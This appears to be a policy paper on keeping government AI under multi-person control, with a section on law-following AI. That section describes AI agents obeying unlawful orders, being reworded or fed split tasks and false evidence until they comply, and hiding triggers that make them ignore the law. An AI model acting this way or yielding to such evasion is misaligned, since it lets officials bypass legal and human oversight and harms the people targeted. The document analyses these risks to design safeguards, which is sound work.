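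Some people also choose not to learn how an AI system reached its conclusion. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They could find out why an AI system had rated one borrower riskier than another, which might have revealed that race or gender played a part. Many chose not to look, most often when their bonus depended on repayment. An official who hopes for promotion has a similar reason to leave the logs unopened. Access therefore works best when her career is also protected, and a panel could require its members to open certain records before signing.

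### Stated reasons and actual causes

An explanation can be true and persuasive without describing what caused the output. A model might write that a man scored 0.9 because he made three trips abroad. He did make the trips, but his score might have been just as high without them. Many models also produce a long "reasoning trace" before they answer, which looks like a record of how they reached the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites evidence that these traces need not reflect the model's internal computations, and adds that the leading developers generally show users a summary instead of the trace. Reading a model's reasoning is also becoming a less reliable way to oversee it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests by the UK's AI Security Institute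 in late 2026 indicated that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

An official can often learn more by changing the input than by reading the explanation. Her engineer copies the man's file, removes his membership of an opposition party and runs the system again. If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.4, his membership raised it, regardless of the explanation. If the score stays the same, membership may still matter indirectly, because his address or the rallies he attended can reveal it. So the engineer should also remove membership and related facts together, and compare the scores of a few hundred party members with those of otherwise similar people.

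For this test, the panel needs a working copy of the AI system version that produced the list, with the same instructions, and a place to run it that the ministry does not control. The ministry could object that giving out copies creates a security risk. In that case, it could let the panel's engineer work in a secure room on its premises, as long as ministry staff can't choose which files she tests or see the results before the panel does.

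Stated reasons are still useful as a list of claims to verify. If one reason is that a suspect bought detonators, the prosecutor can look for the receipt, and a genuine receipt is evidence against him even if the purchase didn't affect his score. She needs the other test to find out whether the system treated people equally when the evidence against them was the same.

A government can also consider this problem when it chooses which AI systems to buy. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. A ministry that accepted this would turn down a slightly more accurate system if nobody could reconstruct how the system reached its decisions.

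### Arguments on both sides, judging first and planted errors

If one-sided reasons encourage deference, one remedy is to give the reviewer the other side as well. Palod and colleagues tested this with 125 high school graduates, who judged whether an AI system had correctly solved difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants knew enough to follow an argument but mostly not enough to solve the problems. Each saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correct judgments. The share of wrong answers they accepted can be calculated from their accuracy and the share of right answers they accepted.

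| What participants saw with the problem | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An explanation in favour of the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

People who saw a favourable explanation accepted more answers, both right and wrong. Those who saw arguments on both sides accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. People who saw the full trace were just as accurate overall, but they accepted more right answers without getting better at catching wrong ones. That difference matters to an approval panel, whose job is to catch orders that should not go ahead. Even the best groups were wrong 40 percent of the time. Each group had only 25 people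 and judged about 100 wrong answers, so chance could explain a gap of six or even eleven points between groups.

If the president controls the system that writes both sides of the argument, it can produce a weak objection followed by a strong reply. So the panel's own adviser should write the opposing argument, with access to the same records.

Recording a judgment before seeing the machine's answer is meant to keep the answer from influencing what the official looks at. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* found that radiologists who saw an AI prediction made less use of the patient's clinical history. Some of this was reasonable, because good advice leaves less for the history to add, but the drop was about 2.6 times what a statistical benchmark justified. It affected all but the most skilled groups. The radiologists still put in effort, but they gave less attention to the history and stayed closer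 to the prediction.

The study concludes that the value of AI advice depends partly on when it arrives. This suggests that the prosecutor should read a suspect's file with the score hidden, write down whether she would approve the arrest, and only then see the score. If she changes her mind, she should write down why. She can do this for the 60 people in her random sample, though not for all 2,000. The procedure is consistent with the earlier proposal that panel members write down their decisions before seeing their colleagues'. Recording a hasty first opinion can also make someone stubborn about it, so she should be free to change hers when the system points to evidence she missed.

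Planted errors test whether reviewers are paying attention. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto the X-rays of ordinary luggage. A clerk who does not work for the president could add 20 invented suspects to the list, each with a flaw such as an alibi on page 3. If the panel approves 15 of them, it missed 75 percent, and everyone learns this before a real operation goes wrong. The clerk then removes the invented names. The tests would also give reviewers a reason to stay alert after months of lists without errors, when people tend to check less critically, as Bollinger and colleagues found.

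A planted alibi tests whether an official notices a problem, but not whether she is willing to refuse a president. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the clerk's inventions and miss the system's own errors, which could look different.

### When ten officials consult the same model

An AI adviser could supply much of what officials lack. It can read all 2,000 files overnight, find the opposition candidates and point out weak evidence. But if every member consults the same model, they may all receive the same mistaken advice on the same day, even though ten different bodies appointed them.

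The shared adviser could mislead all ten officials by accident, for example by wrongly treating a common surname as an alias and telling them that the same innocent people are dangerous. Whoever writes the adviser's instructions, or controls the company that supplies it, could also mislead them on purpose by making it argue for approval in all ten offices. With the earlier illustrative values, ten officials under separate principals had a 0.72 probability of stopping an abusive order. If a shared adviser persuaded all ten to sign in half of all cases and had no effect in the rest, that probability would fall to 0.36.

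The danger is greater if the adviser resembles the system it is supposed to check. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, analyses this for AI models that write software and other models that test it. Let b be the chance that the first system makes an error in a particular case, and t the chance that the second misses it. The share of all cases that end in an undetected error is

average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

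The covariance is positive when the second system tends to miss errors in the same cases where the first tends to make them. Suppose half the names on the list are easy to assess and half are hard. The planning system errs on 1 percent of the easy names and 19 percent of the hard ones, and the adviser misses 10 percent of errors on easy names and 70 percent on hard ones. Averaged over the two halves, the error rate is 10 percent and the miss rate is 40 percent. Undetected errors make up 6.7 percent of all names, more than the 4 percent obtained by multiplying those averages, because both systems do worse on the hard names. Two models that learned from the same data are likely to do badly on the same names.

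Ghanem concludes that separate organisations are not enough for independence. Two institutions can have different staff, budgets and managers and still share blind spots if they license the same model or models with a common ancestor. An adviser's independence also has to be judged against a particular planning system, since the same adviser may be a good check on one system and a poor check on another. The panel can measure this by comparing how often the adviser misses the planning system's own errors with how often it misses errors that people planted. If the two rates are equal, the adviser is independent in this sense. If it misses 60 percent of the system's own errors but only 10 percent of the planted ones, the panel needs a different adviser.

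### Separate advisers for separate institutions

Giving each institution a model from a different company helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. By the same calculation that made nine AI judges worth about two, the three models provided about as much information as 1.2 independent forecasters. Three people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would provide about as much as 2.1.

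The similarity may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed with each other more often when both were wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody has disclosed any link between them. An institution that buys from a different company may therefore still get nearly the same advice.

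A test of legal knowledge is closer to the prosecutor's work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. The models' majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For accuracy alone, ten officials would have done better if they had all used the best model than if they had followed the majority vote.

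In the same results, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, even though a vote often missed the right answer. A panel might therefore do better to treat one dissenting model as a reason for a human to open the file, instead of letting the others outvote it. This would send many sound cases to human reviewers. The extra review is acceptable when the decision is about mass arrests, but probably not for every welfare payment. The method would also fail whenever all the models make the same mistake.

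Separate advisers do more to prevent deliberate manipulation. A president who wants to bias the advice has to influence several suppliers and change several sets of instructions, and an official who notices that only her adviser objects has a reason to ask why. This advantage remains even if the models all make the same unintended mistakes, as long as different people control them. It disappears if all the institutions rent their models through one government contract that the president's staff manage.

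Each additional adviser also costs money, and in classified work each additional supplier is another possible source of leaks. A parliament or a court may have to choose between a weaker model that it runs itself and a stronger one that the executive provides. The stronger model may be the sensible choice for routine drafting, but a somewhat less accurate one that the president can't instruct is probably safer for deciding whether to approve the executive's own operation.

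Checks that do not use a language model can add more variety. A short program that compares the list with the register of candidates does not share a model's blind spots, though it catches only what someone thought to look for. A historian or defence lawyer who reads some of the files without AI help will also make mistakes, but is less likely to make the same ones as a model. On a panel of ten, four members could use AI advisers from separate suppliers, while the other six write their first judgments before consulting any model.

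## Whether a refusal stops the action or is worked around

If the prosecutor finds the opposition candidates on the list and refuses to sign, a president who still wants the arrests can replace her, send the order through another office, redefine the operation so that it no longer needs her approval, or have AI agents do the work her staff would have done. A law that blocks only one of these routes leaves the others available to him.

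### Replacing the official: October 1973

In 1972 burglars working for President Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building. The next spring Elliot Richardson, Nixon's nominee for attorney general, promised the Senate an independent special prosecutor. He appointed Archibald Cox under a Justice Department regulation that allowed Cox's removal only for "extraordinary improprieties".

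Cox subpoenaed Nixon's recordings of nine conversations, and an appeals court upheld the subpoena in October 1973. Nixon instead offered summaries that a senator would check against the tapes, provided Cox agreed never to ask for more. Cox rejected the offer at a press conference on Saturday 20 October.

Nixon ordered Attorney General Richardson to dismiss Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor. Cox's office, the Watergate Special Prosecution Force, recounts in its 1975 report that Richardson resigned instead and that his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job. Robert Bork, the next in seniority, became acting attorney general and dismissed Cox in a two-sentence letter.

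Nixon needed only one willing person at the top of the department. Even if each official in line has a 90 percent chance of refusing, the chance that three in a row refuse is 73 percent, and the chance that ten do is 35 percent.

The refusals still hurt Nixon badly. FBI agents occupied the prosecutors' offices on White House orders, but the staff kept working and a judge protected their files. One White House official called the public reaction a "firestorm", and members of Congress began to talk seriously about impeachment. Three days after Cox's dismissal, Nixon agreed to hand over the tapes. Bork then appointed a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, whom the president could dismiss only with the consent of a group of eight congressional leaders from both parties. Jaworski demanded recordings and documents about 64 more conversations, and in July 1974 the Supreme Court ordered Nixon to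 comply. He resigned on 9 August, days after releasing transcripts in which he ordered steps to hide his aides' involvement from the FBI.

Cox's dismissal would probably have caused an outcry anyway, but it was harder to defend after two of Nixon's own appointees had lost their posts over it. The political damage also took time to build. Nixon was trying to stop an investigation that would last for months, so he gained little from one weekend. Mass arrests, by contrast, could be over before most people heard that anyone had resigned.

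The courts were slower and did not reinstate Cox, who had not asked for his job back. In *Nader v. Bork*, Judge Gerhard Gesell ruled in November 1973 that the dismissal was illegal because the regulation had the force of law. Richardson's promises to the Senate had no legal effect of their own. Bork had cancelled the regulation after dismissing Cox, then issued a nearly identical one less than three weeks later. Gesell called this "a ruse".

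### Who may act for a missing official

Rules on acting officials determine how easily a president can find a replacement who will sign. In the United States, the Vacancies Act of 1998 covers most posts that need Senate confirmation. The "first assistant" to an empty post takes over by default, but the president may instead choose any Senate-confirmed official or certain senior officials from the same agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2026). GAO, which audits the government for Congress, says in its *FAQs on the Vacancies Act* that even someone who became first assistant after the post fell vacant can usually serve.

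A president whose attorney general and deputy both refuse can therefore bring in a loyalist from another department instead of hoping that the third person in line agrees. The Act less clearly applies when he creates the vacancy by firing someone, though senators who debated it in 1998 said it did.

A separate succession law for one office may not stop a president from choosing who takes over. When the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau resigned in 2017, the deputy director was supposed to take over by statute. President Trump instead relied on the Vacancies Act to install his budget director, who ran the bureau for about a year.

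A law could close this route by forbidding acting officials to approve operations and by attaching each refusal to the order rather than to the official who refused. If the prosecutor refused on Monday and lost her post on Tuesday, her refusal would stand. A permanent successor could reverse it only after 30 days, with written reasons that a court could review. The president would gain little by dismissing her that week.

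### Another office or another name

Nixon's aides had bypassed a reluctant agency before. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The aides thought the FBI was pursuing him too slowly, so a White House unit called the Plumbers arranged a burglary of his psychiatrist's office to look for damaging records. A court later convicted four people, including John Ehrlichman, one of Nixon's closest advisers.

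If the Justice Department refuses a president's order, the president could try the immigration service, the army or an intelligence agency, each of which may have its own AI system. To prevent this, the law has to require approval for the action itself, whoever carries it out. It might say that no federal body or contractor may detain people selected by an AI system until the panel has approved. A shared register of orders would also show each office when another has already refused.

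A president can also avoid the panel by splitting up the operation or calling it something else. If arresting more than 100 people requires approval, he can split 2,000 arrests into 20 operations of 100. He can call the arrests "protective custody", or call the AI system an advisory tool because an officer clicks a button at the end. In 2011 President Obama continued air operations over Libya past a 60-day limit on unauthorised "hostilities" by arguing that they were not hostilities. Senior lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department disagreed, but he adopted the view of other government lawyers.

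Officials in the executive branch have little power to insist on the ordinary meaning of a word. The February 2025 executive order *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* makes the president's and attorney general's legal opinions "controlling on all employees" in their official duties. If the attorney general decides that an operation is not a mass arrest, a department lawyer who disagrees must still follow that reading in official work.

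The definition should therefore be based on effects, such as the total number of people that all agencies detain within 30 days, and someone other than the president should decide whether an operation meets it. Any panel member could claim that an operation needs approval, which would pause the operation until a court ruled, within perhaps 48 hours. Members could misuse this power to obstruct lawful operations, but each mistaken claim would delay an operation by at most two days.

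### AI agents that would not refuse, leak or wait

The other three routes still require people to carry out the order. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, argue that AI agents could remove much of this dependence on people. Human staff have reasons to resist an unlawful order, because the law protects them if they refuse, a later president may prosecute them if they obey, and some have moral objections. AI agents have none of these reasons by default, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect the government to want systems that obey their principals, and ultimately the president.

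They also expect fewer leaks. The public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison because people inside the government spoke up. Developers would design government AI agents to protect secrets, so officials might give those agents the most controversial work. It could also be hard to prove that the government was responsible for an agent's online actions, such as hacking a political rival.

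A refusal can also come too late. Suppose AI agents can freeze the bank accounts of 2,000 opposition donors in four minutes, while a judge needs six hours to hear an emergency request. By the time the judge can act, every account is frozen, and the donors have to fight to get their money back. If the system had to notify a court upon approval and then wait 24 hours before acting, the judge could stop it in time.

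The argument is strongest for work that agents can do entirely on computers. Arrests still require people to carry them out in person, as occupying parliament did in Seoul, and those people can refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that AI had not yet transformed the executive branch when they wrote, and that governments adopt software slowly. Their article is a research agenda, so they mostly raise questions. They ask whether government systems could comply automatically with court orders or report abuses to Congress, and where delay by human staff protects liberty and where it is only waste.

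Replacing an official with an AI agent can also remove the person whom a victim could sue. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same, the prisoner cannot sue it, because it is not a legal person. The medical staff are not liable either, because the agent deceived them, and in some states the government is immune.

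A human-officeholder requirement can prevent this workaround if it names the steps that only a human official may take, such as ordering a detention or freezing an account, and makes that official answerable for them. The requirement also has to be set by statute. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) points out that most current limits on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which the president is not legally bound to follow. DiNapoli also asks whether a president could in effect replace cabinet members with AI agents, and whether those agents would count as officers under the Constitution. A statute could specify in advance that an agent's approval does not count as an official's.

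### Void acts and locked systems

A legal veto makes an act invalid if it lacks the required approval. Under the Vacancies Act, for example, an acting official's attempt to perform a post's duties has "no force or effect" if the appointment breaks the Act's rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2022). In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest similar rules for AI. Courts could set aside regulations that came from an AI agent built to ignore the law, and a person tricked into a contract by such an agent could cancel it.

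A technical veto makes the system itself depend on approval. Each of the ten officials keeps a device that holds a secret key. When the system produces an order, it computes a short code from the full text, including every name on the list. Officials who approve the order sign that code with their keys, and the hardware starts the operation only when it has enough valid signatures. If someone adds a name after they sign, the code changes and the signatures no longer match.

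| Situation | The act is void without approval | The system will not run without the keys |
|---|---|---|
| An agency cancels welfare payments | A court can restore them later, with arrears | The payments continue |
| Police arrest 2,000 people | A judge can order their release, perhaps after days | The system produces no arrest orders, but police can still work from a paper list |
| A drone kills someone | A court cannot undo it | The drone does not fire |
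| An attack begins and the officials are out of reach | A commander can act and defend the decision in court | The defence may fail to start |

The legal and technical vetoes work best together. A president may lawfully order engineers to remove a technical lock if no legal rule forbids it. But if the rule is the only barrier, he may break it and finish before a court responds, much as South Korean troops set out under a declaration that lacked the required signatures.

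The lock also has to work when officials are absent. If each of the ten is unreachable 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, all ten are available only 60 percent of the time. If any eight signatures are enough, the system is usable 99 percent of the time, but stopping an order then takes three refusals. Each appointing body could instead name a deputy for its official. With equally reliable deputies, all ten signatures would be available more than 97 percent of the time. The deputy should be able to sign only when the official is absent, and never after the official has refused. Otherwise the president could ask whichever of the two was more willing.

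Engineers could build such controls into AI chips. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this to the iPhone, whose hardware helps Apple control which apps people can install. They suggest chips that would run only agents certified to follow the law. Congress could require the government to run its agents on these chips, which could also check officials' signatures.

### Updates, lost keys and emergencies

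An engineer who installs an update could delete the signature check or lower the number of required signatures from ten to one. Updates should therefore need the same signatures as operations, and engineers from outside the ministry should confirm that the running software matches the approved version. They also need to look for a second copy of the system running elsewhere without the check.

Control over replacing lost keys can matter as much as control over appointments. If the president's office issues replacements, it can report the prosecutor's key as lost and give a new one to a loyalist, without dismissing her. Only the body that appointed her should be able to replace the key, after asking her whether she has lost it. Someone might also force her to sign, so her device could accept a second code that looks normal to anyone watching but blocks the order and alerts a court.

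Emergencies are the hardest case, because a cyberattack could do serious damage while officials gather the required signatures. Some form of override is therefore reasonable. But if the president can trigger it alone, he can declare an emergency whenever the panel refuses. President Yoon declared martial law in South Korea when there was no emergency. A safer override would cover only a short list of defensive actions, such as disconnecting a network under attack, and would exclude arresting politicians. It could require three signatures instead of ten, expire after 12 hours and automatically notify a court and the legislature.

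A determined leader can still ignore the locked system and send police with a paper list. But he then needs hundreds of people to find and arrest the suspects, and they may refuse. The technical veto has made him depend on people again, even though it hasn't stopped him.

### AI trained to refuse unlawful orders

A law-following AI is an agent designed to refuse illegal orders and to carry out legal orders only by legal means. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would cause its principal too much trouble. They propose that agents pass a test of law-following before doing sensitive government work.

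The case for law-following AI agents is strongest in government because punishment is a weak deterrent there. Officials often have immunity, the state usually pays their damages, and a president can pardon crimes. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), few of the more than 40 scholars who met in Cambridge disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials. A law-following agent could also object to steps that never reach the panel, such as an illegal search of someone's tax records.

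How much such a system adds depends on who controls it. With the earlier illustrative values, ten officials under one principal stop an abusive order with probability 0.39. Suppose an AI system would refuse the order half the time if nobody had tampered with it. If the president cannot influence its training, and it refuses independently of the officials, the probability rises to 0.69. If the president can retrain the system by the same means he uses to control the officials, the probability rises from 0.39 by less than one percentage point.

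It is also unclear whose reading of the law the system should follow. If it relies on its own, it may reach odd conclusions and act on them across the whole government. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but many rules that bind the executive never reach a court. O'Keefe and colleagues add that such a prediction must leave out the chance of bribing a judge, hiding evidence or getting a pardon. If the system accepts the president's reading, he can have his lawyers declare the arrests legal. The 2025 executive order binds "employees", which doesn't include AI systems, but a president could have staff write the same rule into the system's instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress may require a system that rejects the president's interpretation.

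Courts are a better authority, but letting one judge change the behaviour of every government agent at once would create a new concentration of power. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of district judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear such disputes first. A law-following system would still not protect against an abusive law. It would have carried out the Hungarian statute that forced older judges to retire, at least until the Constitutional Court struck it down.

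Training makes refusal likely but cannot guarantee it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) argues that developers cannot reduce these systems' behaviour to fixed rules the way they could with ordinary code. Even if a system refuses 99 percent of unlawful requests in a test, staff who reword a request 100 times have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, assuming each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance. They could also divide the work into tasks that look lawful separately, such as collecting addresses and booking buses, or give the system false evidence. A log that links related requests would help, as would a rule that sends the whole series to the panel after the first refusal.

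A system can also change after it passes its test. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) recommends periodic evaluations and disclosure of the system's instructions. Those evaluations should cover the version in use, and someone outside the executive should choose the test cases, since a ministry that chooses its own can leave out the orders it expects to give. Evaluators would also have to look for hidden triggers that make the system ignore the law, and these may be hard to find.

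The government can also use its purchasing contracts to limit refusals by AI. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's purchasing, proposed a contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), under which AI systems "must not refuse" to produce outputs because of a supplier's discretionary policies. The clause covered only lawful purposes and did not require suppliers to retrain their models, so AI systems might still have been able to refuse to break the law. But the supplier and the government could have disagreed about what was lawful. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that a revised proposal in June dropped the ban on refusals after criticism from industry.

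Law-following AI is therefore most useful as an addition to the ten officials. If the AI refuses an order, the order should be paused and the refusal should go straight to the panel and a court, with its reasons. The AI's agreement should never replace a signature, because the president may have influenced its training.

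## Rules that already require several people, measured against the conditions

Governments already require two or more people to agree before anyone launches a nuclear missile, builds certain autonomous weapons or intercepts a phone call. Most of these rules guard against mistakes or disloyal subordinates, and they do little to restrain the person at the top.

### Two officers to launch, one president to decide

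Two officers staff each underground launch centre for American nuclear missiles, and neither can launch alone. Five such crews share control of 50 missiles, and two crews must act to launch them, so one rogue crew cannot start a war. Requiring only two crews keeps the missiles usable if an enemy destroys the other three centres.

This arrangement gives refusals little weight, because a launch would go ahead unless at least four of the five crews refused. If each crew refused half the time, independently of the others, they would stop a launch only 19 percent of the time.

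The US president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. He may consult the defence secretary and the generals, but he doesn't need their agreement. He proves his identity with a code, and the Pentagon sends the crews a short message with the plan, the launch time and proof that the order is genuine, but no reasons for it. The air force chooses the crews and removes officers whose reliability it doubts. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to join a launch crew, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The air force took him off the course and later discharged him.

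A senior commander could refuse an illegal order, but the president could replace him. At a Senate hearing in 2017, Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the nuclear forces, said officers must refuse illegal orders. When a senator asked what would happen next, Kehler said he did not know exactly. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, expected the president to find a new commander or a new defence secretary.

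The usual argument for letting a president alone order a nuclear strike is that he may have less than ten minutes to respond to incoming missiles, which doesn't apply to a first strike. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed in 2018 that before a first strike, the defence secretary should confirm that the order is genuine and the attorney general should confirm that it is legal. But the president can dismiss both officials. A bill by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would instead require a declaration of war from Congress, whose members he cannot dismiss.

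Two U.S. rules on AI in nuclear command keep a human in charge but do not disperse power, because one president acting alone would satisfy both. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a 2024 White House rule against using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from steps critical to a president's nuclear decisions. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that a Senate committee went further in June 2026 and approved a draft ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

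### Three signatures for an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon, meaning one that can select and attack targets by itself once someone activates it. All three must agree before formal development begins, and three must agree again before the military fields the weapon. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or missions requires a new review.

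The president nominates all four officials, subject to Senate confirmation, and can remove them from their posts without giving a reason. The president already had this power before *Slaughter*, which concerned agencies outside the departments. By the earlier standard, the officials have a common principal, even though they work in different offices and know different things.

The three reviewers see far more than a missile crew does, because they can draw on test results and a working group that includes lawyers and testing experts. But they review a type of weapon, not the orders people later give it. A weapon that all three approve in 2026 could fire on a crowd in 2028 without any of them knowing beforehand.

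All three must approve a weapon, so one refusal should stop it. However, the deputy defence secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need" (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). The deputy also supervises the manager who directs the purchase and deployment of many unmanned systems, according to the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*. (The Pentagon now uses both department names.) The person who can waive the review is therefore also responsible for a programme it may delay.

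The defence secretary must report each waiver to Congress within 30 days, giving the reason for it, the weapon and how long the waiver should last, according to the text in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws. These reports help Congress notice a pattern of waivers, though a weapon may already be in use by the time Congress learns of its waiver.

Many systems never need the three signatures. The directive exempts weapons that attack only targets a person has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks by striking objects such as missiles. It does not cover cyber tools. Software that recommends targets is harder to classify. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides what to strike should count as a weapon. If it doesn't count as one, a system may avoid the senior review because an officer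 clicks through its list of targets. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons the review covers, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders can hardly check how it classifies these systems.

The directive's future was unsettled in late 2026. On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

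The update must also ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). This would help stop a junior officer from misusing them, but it would not protect against an unlawful order from the top, and might make such an order easier to carry out.

Because the directive is Pentagon policy, the department's leaders can drop a required signature without a vote in Congress. They only have to notify the defence committees within 30 days. The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the existing review into law and require weapons to keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still calling for strong safeguards in the bill.

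A statute would make the review harder to abolish, but the president would still choose and dismiss the reviewers. They could also have less test evidence to examine. The draft would have the Pentagon's operational testing office confirm that the weapons work as expected, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

### Two people to confirm a face

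Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act applies to remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule does not cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, as at a passport gate.

The police force or company that uses the system chooses the two people and can usually reassign or dismiss them. An explanatory recital in the Act says they may come from the same organisation and that one of them may be the person operating the system. It may be enough for the system to log their separate verifications automatically.

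These people compare faces, so the rule can prevent the arrest of someone who merely resembles a suspect, but it gives them no say in why the police want the person. If a government uses the system to find an opposition leader at a rally and the match is correct, two honest officers will confirm it.

The wording also does not forbid the police to consult a third officer if one of the first two rejects a match. Suppose each officer wrongly confirms a false match 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. Two officers will both confirm it 1 percent of the time. But if the police may ask up to ten officers until two agree, they will get two confirmations of a false match 26 percent of the time. A rule that the first two answers are final would prevent this.

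The two-person rule has a broad exception. It does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, so a government with a parliamentary majority could exempt its own police. The Act originally set these rules to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest.

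Another part of the Act comes closer to dispersing power. Since February 2025 it has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim. Each use needs approval from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. In an emergency the police may start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. One judge from outside the police is probably a greater obstacle to an abusive search than two police officers.

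### A minister and a judge for British surveillance

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires what lawyers call a double lock on warrants to intercept someone's communications. A minister decides whether to issue the warrant, and a judicial commissioner must approve it before it takes effect.

The prime minister chooses the minister and can dismiss them at any time. The prime minister also appoints the commissioners, but they must hold or have held high judicial office and be jointly recommended by the justice minister and the most senior judges of England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland. To remove a commissioner before their term ends, both Houses of Parliament normally have to pass a resolution. The prime minister can act alone only in narrow cases such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence. The need for both Houses to agree protects commissioners, because a prime minister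 usually controls the House of Commons but not the House of Lords.

The commissioners' term is the weak point in their independence. They serve for three years and may be reappointed, so one who wants to stay has some reason to avoid annoying the government. But many have already retired from the bench and have little left to gain from the government, like the wing commander near retirement whose position reassured the judges in *Cooper*.

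Commissioners see the minister's reasons and can demand further information, which the agencies must provide by law. They apply the principles a court uses to review a government decision, so they examine whether the minister could properly find the warrant necessary and proportionate rather than decide the case afresh. If a commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the group, to decide instead. A refusal by the head is final, so the minister gets at most one more attempt and cannot choose who hears it. If the two commissioners would each independently refuse a bad warrant 80 percent of the time, both would refuse it 64 percent of the time.

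The Act adds a third approval, from the prime minister, for warrants to intercept a member of Parliament's communications. This helps if a minister acts without the prime minister's knowledge, but not if the prime minister wants to spy on an opponent. In that case, the commissioner is still the only person in the process whom the prime minister cannot easily replace.

### What a low refusal rate can mean

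Judicial commissioners refuse only a small fraction of the warrants they review. Critics take this as a sign of deference, while officials reply that they prepare applications carefully because they know a judge will read them. The refusal rate fits both explanations.

Suppose commissioners refuse ten of 1,000 applications. They may have caught every unlawful application if there were only ten, but they caught at most 5 percent if there were 200. The refusal rate is 1 percent in both cases, so it doesn't show what share of unlawful applications they catch. It also leaves out the applications that officials never wrote because they expected a refusal, and deterring those may be the main benefit of having a judge.

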